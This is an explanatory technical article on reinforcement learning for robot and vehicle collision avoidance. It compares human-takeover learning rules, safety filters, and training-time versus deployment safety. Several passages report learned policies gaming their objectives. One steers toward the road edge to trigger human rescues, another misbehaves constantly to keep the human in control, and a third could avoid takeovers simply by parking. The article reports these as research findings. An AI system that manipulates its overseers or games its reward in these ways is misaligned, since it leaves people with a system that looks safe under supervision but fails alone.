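# Human Intervention and Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Navigation

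## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous for a machine that moves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its best-known early successes were in games, and researchers now apply it to drones, delivery robots and cars, which have to reach a destination without hitting anything. Trial and error is dangerous for these machines because a crash, unlike a lost game, cannot be undone. Engineers therefore try to keep a machine from learning through crashes by having a person take control before a collision, or by putting mathematical limits and automatic checks on what the machine does. For all of these methods, it is hard to know how far results from a simulator, or from a machine with a person standing by,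 apply to a physical machine operating alone.

### The learning loop

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels down an office corridor. Ten times a second, its sensors measure the distance to each wall, its own speed, and the positions of nearby people and boxes. Together, these measurements form the *state*. The robot responds with an *action*, here one number for steering and one for speed. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the learned rule that maps states to actions. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number set by rules the designers choose in advance, such as +1 for every metre towards the destination and −100 for hitting something.

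The learner does not chase the next reward alone. As Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, set out the standard formulation, it looks for the policy with the highest *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and the robot takes ten steps a second, a collision five seconds away weighs about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a collision thirty seconds away about 5%. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates how well things will go after a given action in a given state. With an accurate value function, the robot can slow down before a blind corner even though nothing bad has happened yet.

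Training runs in episodes. In each one, the robot drives until it reaches its destination, crashes or runs out of time, and then starts again. Each step adds one record (state, action, reward, next state), which the algorithm uses to improve the policy. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, puts the number of records needed at thousands or millions, with catastrophic failures possible along the way. A million steps would keep the corridor robot driving for about 28 hours, and the early hours are the most dangerous because an untrained policy steers more or less at random.

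### Copying a driver, and why small errors grow

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the recorded or live actions of someone who can already drive the robot. A person steers the robot down the corridor a few dozen times, and an algorithm fits a policy to the recordings, so the robot learns without crashing. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) describes one success, a car whose policy turned camera images into steering commands after training on about a hundred hours of human driving data.

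If the copy is slightly wrong, the robot might drift ten centimetres towards the left wall. The person never drove that close to it, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there, and the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on the damage grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the result in its usual form, in which a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance ε of making its first mistake, and after that it may err at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

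For one minute in the corridor, T is 600 steps. Suppose the policy errs once in a thousand steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.6. The bound allows up to 360. That is a worst case, but in some problems the damage does grow quadratically with T.

The worst case is even worse for actions that vary continuously, such as steering and speed. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some systems, when a smooth, deterministic policy imitates a smooth, deterministic expert, its error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system damps out small disturbances. They constructed these systems for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that every robot will behave this way. They also found that policies that commit to several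 actions at a time did better in experiments, and that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations keep the error limited.

Plain copying can fail badly in driving. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded an hour of expert driving in a simulator. The expert reached the destination in 98% of episodes, but a policy that copied the recordings did so in only 1% of test episodes. Compounding error may not fully explain the gap, because an hour is not much data.

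The standard remedy is to collect the expert's corrections in the states the learned policy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state it reaches, adds the answers to the data, retrains, and repeats. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats it as a standard method. With enough rounds, the extra penalty grows roughly as uTε, in proportion to the task's length T rather than its square, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert drives from then on. For a robot ten centimetres off its line, u is small because a good driver is back on course within a few steps. But Ross and colleagues also point out that u can be as large as T, in which case the advantage disappears. A collision that ends the run seems to be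 such a case. In its simplest form, DAgger also leaves the imperfect policy in control while the expert only supplies labels, so the robot can still drive into a wall during data collection.

### A collision has to happen before it can teach

Reinforcement learning does not depend on the expert's recordings, but it has a deeper problem. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state that a *model-free* learner without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. Such a learner learns a policy or a value function but no model that predicts what the world will do next. The corridor robot can drive a thousand metres over clear floor without learning anything about glass doors, because the penalty of −100 has no effect until it collides with something.

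The words "or a similar one" matter because neural networks generalise. A bump against a cardboard box may be enough to make the robot avoid suitcases, but it may not make the robot avoid a toddler. A learner with a predictive model might do better. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists avoid a substance to which nobody has ever been exposed. However, the learner would first have to acquire a model accurate enough to trust.

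Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone for crashing and flew it into objects 11,500 times. From those flights they trained a policy that navigated cluttered spaces with people moving about in them. Learning from real crashes can therefore work where a crash does little damage, but it is not an option for a car.

A learner may also forget what it has learned. In a version of the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues declared one zone of the screen catastrophic. A person first blocked every entry into the zone, and then a large penalty for entering replaced the blocking. The program mostly stayed out, but its rate of catastrophes seemed to settle at a low level above zero. It appears that as catastrophes became rare, further training made the program forget what it had learned about them. In a related run, after the program had mastered the game,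 the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Pong is very different from navigating a corridor, and the algorithms date from 2017, but the mechanism does not depend on the game, because a policy that gets better at avoiding collisions also gets less new data about them.

Even a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this danger without some kind of help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a two-action puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing observable distinguishes them beforehand, so no learner can guarantee a good outcome. The paper groups the possible solutions by the assumption each one adds: that every error is recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge of what is dangerous,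 or that someone outside can help.

### Three responses

Engineers have an answer to each assumption. Simulation makes errors recoverable, since a virtual robot that hits a wall can restart a moment later. It also keeps people out of danger, which is why Li and colleagues ran their driving experiments in simulation. But errors on a physical machine can't be undone this way, and the finished policy may perform differently there than it did in simulation, a difference called the *transfer gap*. Saunders and colleagues were particularly concerned that people are among the hardest things to simulate accurately, since safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

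Outside help usually means a *supervisor*, a person who watches the machine during training or operation and can take control. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the supervisor's action replaces the machine's. It prevents the collision and provides an example of what to do instead, which various learning rules can use to train the policy. Takeovers suit dangers that a person can see coming and avert at the last moment, at speeds that leave time to react. They are therefore easier to use with a corridor robot at walking pace than with a car on a motorway. They also require the supervisor's attention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems for training physical robots generally leave monitoring, timing and correction to the operator. Its own method gives much of that work to a learned program but keeps the human takeover as a backstop. Theory suggests that this backstop is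 hard to give up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The need for help can fade over time only under further assumptions, such as that the mentor's way of acting can be learned.

Designers can build prior knowledge into reinforcement learning through constraints and filters. A constraint changes the learning problem so that the machine must maximise its return while keeping collisions within a limit. Some constrained methods have to break the limit during training to learn where it lies. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if it could lead to a collision, so a command to speed up towards the glass door becomes a command to brake. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety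 Filtering* (2025) presents such filters as a promising way to provide assurances, both during and after training, that reinforcement learning otherwise lacks. A filter's guarantees depend on how well its designers know the machine and its surroundings.

### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

Studies of takeovers share a simple formula, which Li and colleagues apply to a simulated car and *HAIM-DRL* (2024) to another driving system:

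executed action = I × human action + (1 − I) × machine action

I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. If the policy proposes 5 degrees left, towards a trolley, and the supervisor steers 20 degrees right, the robot turns the full 20 degrees right. The *takeover rate* is the average of I over all time steps, or the share of steps the supervisor controls. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the human drove for about 8,300 of 30,000 steps, a rate of 28%.

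Collisions depend on the executed action, so a low collision count during training reflects both the supervisor and the policy. Once the supervisor leaves, I is 0 at every step and the machine always executes the policy's own action. Evaluating safety therefore requires two measures. *Training-time safety* is how few safety violations occur while the policy is still learning, and *deployment safety* is how few the finished policy causes with no supervisor present. A *safety violation* is a harmful event, usually a collision, counted according to each study's definition. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes safe exploration from safe execution.

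Making training safer does not necessarily make the finished policy safer. With a human supervisor, the method of Li and colleagues caused about 30 safety violations during all of training, while a standard reinforcement learner with a penalty for collisions caused about 2,770. When both then drove alone through 50 unfamiliar scenes, they averaged 0.79 and 0.73 violations per episode respectively, a difference well within the spread between runs. Most of the reduction in training violations came from learning faster. The supervised policy trained for 30,000 steps and the standard learner for a million, so the standard learner's rate of violations per step was less than three times as high.

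A human supervisor can even make the finished policy worse. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that discourages takeovers, the policy learned to steer toward the edge of the road, because this reliably made the human take over and drive well. When tested without the human, it kept leaving the road and never reached its destination. This was a single run, but *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the same danger of over-reliance when humans intervene often.

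Filters carry a similar risk. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. With a filter active and unsafe starting positions excluded, 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67 to 83% without these measures. (The path ran slightly outside the permitted area, which gave an unfiltered learner an incentive to leave that area.) When the experimenters switched the filter off, all the policies broke the limits. The score of one policy trained with the filter fell from 214 out of 250 to 31, although heavier penalties for needing correction largely prevented such a collapse. Unlike a supervisor, a filter can stay on board. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes it a design rule to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it. Safety in deployment then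 depends on the policy and the filter together, so testing either one alone would not measure it.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these methods comes in five kinds. A proof shows what must be true if its assumptions hold, but not whether a particular corridor satisfies them. Simulator experiments can repeat identical situations thousands of times, which makes them the fairest way to compare methods within the simulated world. Studies of supervisors show how reliably a person, or a program standing in for one, intervenes in time. Trials on physical machines show that a method works with real sensors and motors, though usually over few runs and under uneven conditions. *DoShiCo Challenge* (2017) points out that a drone's battery state affects the result and that one crash can spoil every later flight. Records from public roads show what happens among people who never agreed to take part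 in an experiment, but they seldom show which training method was responsible for the results.

An incident in Tallinn in October 2026 illustrates that last kind. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked hard to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. The robot left the scene. The article does not cover whether or how the robot had learned to drive. A simulator that counts only contact between the robot and other objects would not record a passenger falling inside a braking bus.

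## How a human takeover becomes a training signal

A takeover changes the robot's course at once, but the policy doesn't change until a learning algorithm turns the takeover into a correction. For each step in the corridor, the algorithm has the state s, the machine's proposed action aₘ, the takeover indicator I, the human's action aₕ if there was one, and the next state s′. These data don't specify how the policy should change, so designers have to infer it. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, list three possible inferences: the human's action was good, the machine's overridden action was bad, and an action that the human left alone was acceptable. Any of these can be false, and the learning rules differ mainly in which ones they use.

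The supervisor's purpose also matters, since they may take over to pull the robot back from a wall or to show it how to get round a trolley. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such protective withdrawals and recovery demonstrations carry different signals, and recommends storing the trigger of each takeover along with the proposed and executed actions. Most of the rules below use only I and the two actions, so they treat both kinds of takeover alike.

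### Copying the supervisor

The oldest of these rules treats a takeover as a short driving lesson. In a common variant of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the machine executes the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people drive badly under these conditions. Someone whose steering takes effect only now and then perceives a lag and overcorrects. Their human-gated version therefore gives the supervisor full control from the start of a takeover until the supervisor hands control back:

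1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let it drive. The supervisor has in mind a *permitted set* of safe states and takes over when the robot leaves it, so I = 1 outside the set and 0 inside.
3. Record the pairs (s, aₕ) while the supervisor steers back into the permitted set, and record nothing while the machine drives.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

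With the usual squared error, retraining means finding the policy π that minimises

L(π) = E[ ‖π(s) − aₕ‖² ]

where E is the average over the recorded human steps and ‖·‖ is the size of the difference. If the supervisor steered 20 degrees right where the policy would steer 5 degrees left, the error is 25 degrees and its square is 625. A policy that has learned to steer 15 degrees right in that state has a squared error of only 25.

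In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the human sees the full state while the policy receives only sensor readings. If the supervisor slows down after hearing a child behind a door, the policy gets an example of slowing down with no cause in its sensor readings. They also restrict the method to settings where a person can recognise danger and react to it quickly. As a by-product, HG-DAgger produces a warning signal. The policy consists of several networks, and the algorithm records how much they disagree at each takeover. The average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold for "doubt". Kelly and colleagues suggest that exceeding this threshold could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

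HG-DAgger throws away every step that the machine drove. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, object that retraining without those steps can change the policy so much that it starts to fail in new places, where nobody has yet corrected it. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), copies both drivers:

L(π) = E_human[ ‖π(s) − aₕ‖² ] + E_machine[ ‖π(s) − aₘ‖² ]

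The first average covers takeover steps, and the second covers the machine's own steps, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. Because the two averages have equal weight, scarce human steps count for more. With 1,000 human steps and 9,000 machine steps, each human step weighs nine times as much as a machine step. Mandlekar and colleagues designed this for robot arms, whose tasks contain *bottlenecks*, places where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and let go just after it, so giving takeovers extra weight emphasizes the bottlenecks. A narrow doorway would be a bottleneck for the corridor robot. The drawback is that IWR also copies the machine steps that led to the takeover, though at a lower weight.

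Both methods are limited by what the supervisor demonstrates. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes instead of staying out of the situation. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a formal counterexample. A policy trained by HG-DAgger can imitate every recovery perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for one, because its loss has no term for leaving the permitted set.

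### Penalising the machine

Luo and colleagues drop the assumption that the supervisor drives well. People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it, so RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) bases its reward only on when takeovers happen. The last step before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize return.

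Suppose the corridor robot is heading for a trolley and the supervisor will take over in five seconds, or fifty steps. With γ = 0.99, driving straight on has a value of −0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.6, while an action that leads around the trolley without a takeover has a value of 0. The policy therefore learns to turn away early rather than copy the supervisor, even if the supervisor has only ever braked at the last moment.

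RLIF needs takeovers to come at informative moments. Luo and colleagues model the supervisor as follows:

P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, aₕ) > Q_ref(s, aₘ) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref is the supervisor's own estimate of how well things will go after an action, and δ is the amount of inferior driving the supervisor tolerates. The reliability β is more than one half, typically 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of missing a bad action and a 5% chance of overriding a good one. The model separates judging from driving: Q_ref can be accurate even if aₕ is clumsy. Under this model, they prove that

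V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the best achievable return, V_RLIF the return of the learned policy, V_ref the return of the policy the supervisor uses as a standard, and V_exp the return when the supervisor drives. The rate ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's or the standard's, whichever is higher. The matching bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with V* − V_exp, so a supervisor who judges well but drives poorly limits DAgger more than RLIF. The last term can be large, since it equals 100δε at γ = 0.99, and a tolerant supervisor makes the guarantee weak. The proof also assumes that neither the supervisor's driving nor the standard would trigger more takeovers than necessary.

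A policy trained only to avoid takeovers can meet that goal simply by parking. In the model above, the supervisor would take over from a parked robot because Q_ref includes progress towards the destination, but a real supervisor who only guards against collisions might not. The policy also avoids penalties when an inattentive supervisor fails to intervene. *Physical AI* warns that fewer takeovers do not necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase.

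Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, keep the ordinary reward r, which includes progress, and subtract a penalty b for each step under human control:

r′ = r − b·I

IARL was developed for drones. Since the supervisor prevents all collisions during training, the drone learns about them only from the penalty for a takeover.

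The rest of IARL follows from asking who chose each action. A standard *policy gradient* algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ Ψₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and Ψₜ measures how much better things went after step t than expected. Minimising L makes actions with a positive Ψ more likely and actions with a negative Ψ less likely. The formula assumes that π_θ chose every action, which is false when a supervisor sometimes takes over. If p(s) is the probability of a takeover in state s and π_h describes how the human acts, the executed actions come from a mixture:

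π_mix(a|s) = p(s)·π_h(a|s) + (1 − p(s))·π_θ(a|s)

Wang and colleagues therefore put π_mix in place of π_θ and differentiate with respect to θ. Changing the network's weights does not change p or π_h, so the first term drops out:

∇ log π_mix = (1 − p)·∇π_θ / π_mix = K·∇ log π_θ, with K = (1 − p)·π_θ / π_mix

By Bayes' rule, K is the probability that the machine was in control, given that action a occurred in state s. It is 0 where the supervisor always takes over and 1 where the supervisor never does. The algorithm cannot calculate K because it does not know p, but it does know who was in control at each step, so it uses 1 − I instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation in states where the supervisor takes over only some of the time, though they found the errors acceptable in practice. The loss then contains only the machine's own steps:

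L(θ) = −E[ Σ_{I=0} Ψₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The algorithm *masks* the policy gradient during takeovers. Otherwise, the penalty b could make Ψ negative during a rescue, and the update would then make the human's good swerve less likely. The value function still learns from every step, so the penalty lowers Ψ for the machine's actions leading up to the takeover, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The mask also leaves a hole. The policy now learns nothing about what to do in states where the supervisor was driving, and it may well end up in such states when it operates alone. Wang and colleagues fill the hole by copying the human there:

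L(θ) = −E[ Σ_{I=0} Ψₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ] + α·E[ Σ_{I=1} ‖μ_θ(sₜ) − aₕ,ₜ‖² ]

μ_θ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and α sets the weight of copying the human. The paper's formula puts the minus sign in front of both terms, evidently a misprint, since that would reward the policy for moving away from the human's actions. The first term trains the drone to avoid takeovers, and the second trains it in what to do if it gets into trouble anyway.

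IARL applies a penalty of b at every step of a takeover, so a two-second takeover at ten steps per second incurs a total penalty of 20b, even though the supervisor decides how long to keep control. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalizes only the first step, on the grounds that the later states result from the human's driving and give no reason to punish the policy.

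### When nobody takes over

Most steps in a training run involve no takeover, and Spencer and colleagues use these steps as evidence too. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the supervisor has a notion of "good enough" behavior and takes over as soon as the robot falls short of it. A policy may therefore take a different path down a corridor from the one the supervisor would choose, as long as the supervisor sees no need to correct it.

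EIL learns a cost score c(s, a), for which lower is better, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest score. On Spencer and colleagues' small robot car, the choice was among 64 short manoeuvres. Suppose the supervisor takes over after fifty steps. EIL treats the first 35 as acceptable, the last 15 before the takeover as bad, and the supervisor's own steps as examples to follow. Each group has its own loss:

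- acceptable steps: max(0, c(s, a) − B)
- bad steps: max(0, B − c(s, a))
- human steps: Σ over other actions a′ of max(0, c(s, aₕ) − c(s, a′))

Spencer and colleagues set B, the boundary between acceptable and bad scores, to 0. An acceptable step with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total, while one with a score of −0.2 adds nothing, however much it differs from what the human would have done. The learner only has to put each step on the correct side of the boundary, which takes less data than learning exact values. The third loss is stricter because it requires the human's action to score at least as well as every alternative.

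The total loss is the sum of the first two losses plus λ times the third. Keeping only the third gives HG-DAgger. The first two don't require any human driving, so EIL could learn from a supervisor who has only an emergency stop button. EIL's weakness is that it treats a lack of intervention as approval. If the supervisor is looking at a phone during a near miss, EIL would label the near miss as acceptable.

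### Policies that provoke takeovers

Combining the inferences carelessly can teach a policy to misbehave. If human actions count as good, and the human acts only when the machine goes wrong, the policy is rewarded for going wrong. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct case, which gives a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones. Reinforcement learning calculates the value of an action partly from the state that follows it, and an overridden action has no following state because the machine never executed it, so only the +1 remains. With γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the human in control forever receives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while a policy that drives perfectly receives nothing. In the paper's preliminary experiment, the policy constantly misbehaved so that the human would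 always take control, and it learned nothing useful.

The same incentive can arise without an explicit reward. One of the three objectives in Li and colleagues' Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) counters this incentive.

The first objective is a *proxy value* Q(s, a), which stands in for a reward. Training lowers

E[ I·(Q(s, aₘ) − Q(s, aₕ)) ]

and so raises the value of the human's action above that of the machine's during takeovers. A second part of the training makes the value of each executed action agree with the discounted value of what comes next, which carries these preferences back to earlier states.

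The second objective is *entropy*, which measures how varied the policy's actions are. Unless the policy explores widely within the limits the human permits, it seldom reaches states with a high proxy value, and the human's preferences spread to few other states.

The third objective is to need few takeovers. HACO charges a cost at the first step of each takeover and learns an intervention value, the discounted sum of the costs to come:

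Q_int(s, a) = cost + γ·E[ Q_int(s′, a′) ]

The policy then maximises all three together:

E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − Q_int(s, a) ]

Here α sets the weight of entropy. Removing the third objective led the policy to steer for the edge of the road. Q describes how well things go while a supervisor is present, so that move can have a high proxy value. Suppose its proxy value is 0.9 and that of ordinary driving is 0.7. On proxy value alone, the policy heads for the edge. If the expected takeover gives the move an intervention value of 0.5, subtracting it leaves only 0.4, and the policy favors ordinary driving. An intervention value that is too small would leave the incentive to steer for the edge in place.

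### Labels that spread without a reward

Peng, Mo and colleagues solve the problem of the missing next state differently. In Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the labels +1 and −1 are target values, which apply directly to Q and need no following state. For takeover steps, training minimises

L_label = E[ (Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₘ) + 1)² ]

and for all steps, with or without a takeover, it also minimises

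L_spread = E[ (Q(s, a) − γ·max Q̄(s′, a′))² ]

where a is the executed action, Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The second formula is the standard way of learning a value function by *temporal differences*, with the reward left out. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q.

Multiplying out the squares shows how PVP relates to HACO:

Q(s, aₕ)² + Q(s, aₘ)² + 2 + 2·(Q(s, aₘ) − Q(s, aₕ))

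The last part is HACO's first objective, doubled. Alone, it has no minimum, because training can always lower it by pushing the two values further apart. Adding the squared terms creates a minimum where the values are +1 and −1. Peng and colleagues describe PVP as a form of conservative Q-learning with an added term that keeps the values bounded. Conservative Q-learning is a method for learning from recorded data without overestimating untested actions.

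If the supervisor brakes in front of a glass door where the policy would have accelerated, PVP labels braking +1 and accelerating −1. The version for continuous actions propagates these values using the policy's own next action instead of the maximum over actions. While the policy would still accelerate at the door, a low value spreads back along the corridor and makes the approach unattractive. Once the policy has learned to brake, the state at the door has a value of about 1, the step before it about 0.99, and a step five seconds earlier about 0.6. A state's value therefore depends on whether the policy can handle what follows. Unlike HACO, PVP has no lasting penalty for needing a rescue. Judging by the formulas, an approach that ends in a hard stop can have a high value once the policy has mastered the stop, even if a gentler route would have been better.

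PVP stores human and machine steps separately and draws equally from both, as IWR does. Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, and without this balance the policy can forget brief manoeuvres such as pulling away from a standstill. Peng and colleagues also removed random variation from the policy's actions because supervisors found a jittery machine tiring to monitor. HACO's entropy objective encourages such variation, which helps the algorithm explore but may tire the supervisor.

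PVP4Real, which Peng, Liu and Zhou developed for physical robots, adds direct copying to PVP. Its value function uses the same two losses, and its policy minimises

L(π) = −E[ Q(s, a) ] − E[ I·log π(aₕ|s) ]

where the a in the first term comes from the policy. The second term makes the human's actions more probable in takeover states and keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data cover. PVP4Real thus uses all three inferences. It handles the third more cautiously than EIL, because a step without a takeover gets no "acceptable" label, only the discounted value of what came after it.

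*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) replaces PVP's single value with a distribution of possible returns. Its method, H-DSAC, predicts a mean Q and a standard deviation σ for each action and pulls the distribution towards +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones. For a human action, the strength of the pull on the mean is proportional to (1 − Q)/σ². At the same Q, the mean moves a quarter as fast when σ = 1 as when σ = 0.5. If the supervisor brakes for a half-open door one day and drives past it the next, the labels conflict and σ can grow, which reduces the influence of each new label. The rest resembles PVP. Temporal-difference learning spreads the values without a reward, and the policy maximises the mean plus an entropy bonus.

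### Takeovers that come late

All these rules link a takeover to the action the machine proposed at that moment or just before it, but people need time to react. Suppose the corridor robot speeds up towards a trolley and the supervisor takes over 0.7 seconds later. Seven steps have passed, and the policy may already be braking. In that case, RLIF assigns its −1 to a braking step, while PVP labels the machine's braking −1 and the human's almost identical braking +1. If the network cannot tell the two apart, the value that best fits both labels is 0, so braking is undervalued even though it is the correct response. With RLIF, more experience can partly correct the mistake, because speeding up leads to takeovers more often than braking does. Peng and colleagues note that PVP does not explicitly account for human delay.

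Li and colleagues met this problem when they chose HACO's takeover cost. A flat cost of 1 is the simplest option, but it punishes a machine that has already corrected itself. They made the cost depend on how far the two actions point in different directions:

cost = 1 − (aₘ · aₕ) / (‖aₘ‖ ‖aₕ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the actions, so the cost ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. For example, each action could be a pair (steering, acceleration), with negative acceleration for braking. A human who turns slightly and brakes hard might then choose (0.2, −0.8).

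If the machine proposed (0.2, 0.8), the same turn at full speed, the dot product aₘ · aₕ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.60. Both actions have length √0.68, so the cosine is −0.60/0.68 = −0.88 and the cost is about 1.88. If the machine was already braking at (0.2, −0.6), the dot product is 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52 and the product of the lengths is about 0.5215, so the cost is about 0.003, whereas a flat penalty would be the same in both cases.

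The cosine ignores how strong an action is. A machine that proposed (0.05, −0.2) would brake only a quarter as hard as the human and might well hit the trolley, but its action points in the same direction, so the cost is 0. The proxy value is still higher for the human's harder braking. The cosine cost also doesn't identify the real mistake, which happened seven steps earlier. It only avoids penalising the wrong action, and the value functions have to trace the problem back to its source.

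Other methods explicitly assign blame to steps before the takeover. EIL marks the last 15 steps as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose that number to match how far ahead their robot car planned, about three metres, and the resulting window was usually longer than the human's reaction time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) extends the idea to distracted supervisors and to small errors that become visible only after they accumulate, as when a robot slowly veers off its path. These delays require a much larger window, which includes more good actions. The paper's method, LfDI, therefore also uses where and when takeovers happen to work out which steps to blame.

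*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, penalizes the steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. The last step before the takeover loses λ from its reward, and the step i places earlier loses λρⁱ, where ρ, at most 1, controls how quickly the penalty shrinks. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the last step loses 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. This suits cases where the mistake was probably recent, but if the supervisor is consistently 0.7 seconds late, the largest penalty would still fall on the wrong step.

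For cars, *Improving While Deployed* (2026) moves the human's correction earlier in the training data. Its training examples are planned paths several seconds long, and a path that begins before a takeover combines the machine's mistake with the human's late response. The method adds versions in which the correction starts half a second earlier, a second earlier, and so on. It also keeps unshifted alternatives, since an early swerve may be unsuitable or the takeover may have been unnecessary.

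Training also requires deciding which steps to credit or blame for how a run ends. If the robot reaches its destination after a human rescue, labelling every step a success would reinforce the driving that made the rescue necessary, and if it crashes later, labelling every step a failure would punish the rescue. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which trains large robot models that work from images and instructions, applies the outcome label only to the steps the robot takes after the human hands back control. The human's steps serve as examples to copy, and the steps before the takeover get no outcome label.

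### Extending a takeover to predicted states

If the supervisor steers away from the trolley early, the robot never gets close to it, so the data contain no example of what to do there. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use predictions to supply the missing states.

At each decision point, the policy proposes an action, and a simple model predicts the robot's path over the next H steps if it repeats that action. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over for those H steps if it looks unsafe. In the driving version, H is 10 steps, or one second. The supervisor can react sooner with the display because they don't have to guess where the robot is heading.

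The algorithm then assumes that the human would prefer aₕ to aₘ in the current state and also in the first L predicted states, ŝ₁ to ŝ_L. One takeover thus produces a whole series of comparisons, which train the policy through the loss

L_pref = −E[ log σ( β log π(aₕ|ŝ) − β log π(aₘ|ŝ) ) ]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference in probability. If the policy considers both actions equally likely, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the human's action ten times as likely lowers it to about 0.58. Cai and colleagues add an ordinary imitation loss, −E[log π(aₕ|s)], for the states in which the human really drove. This keeps the policy from straying too far from the demonstrations.

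The number L, the *preference horizon*, involves a compromise. Suppose that the human steers 20 degrees right when the trolley is still a metre and a half away. At 1.4 metres the same action is still sensible. At half a metre it might drive the robot into the trolley's corner, and the right response would be to stop. A long horizon therefore fills the data with wrong advice, while a short one leaves out the dangerous states. Cai and colleagues express the compromise in a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the human:

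J(π_h) − J(π) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

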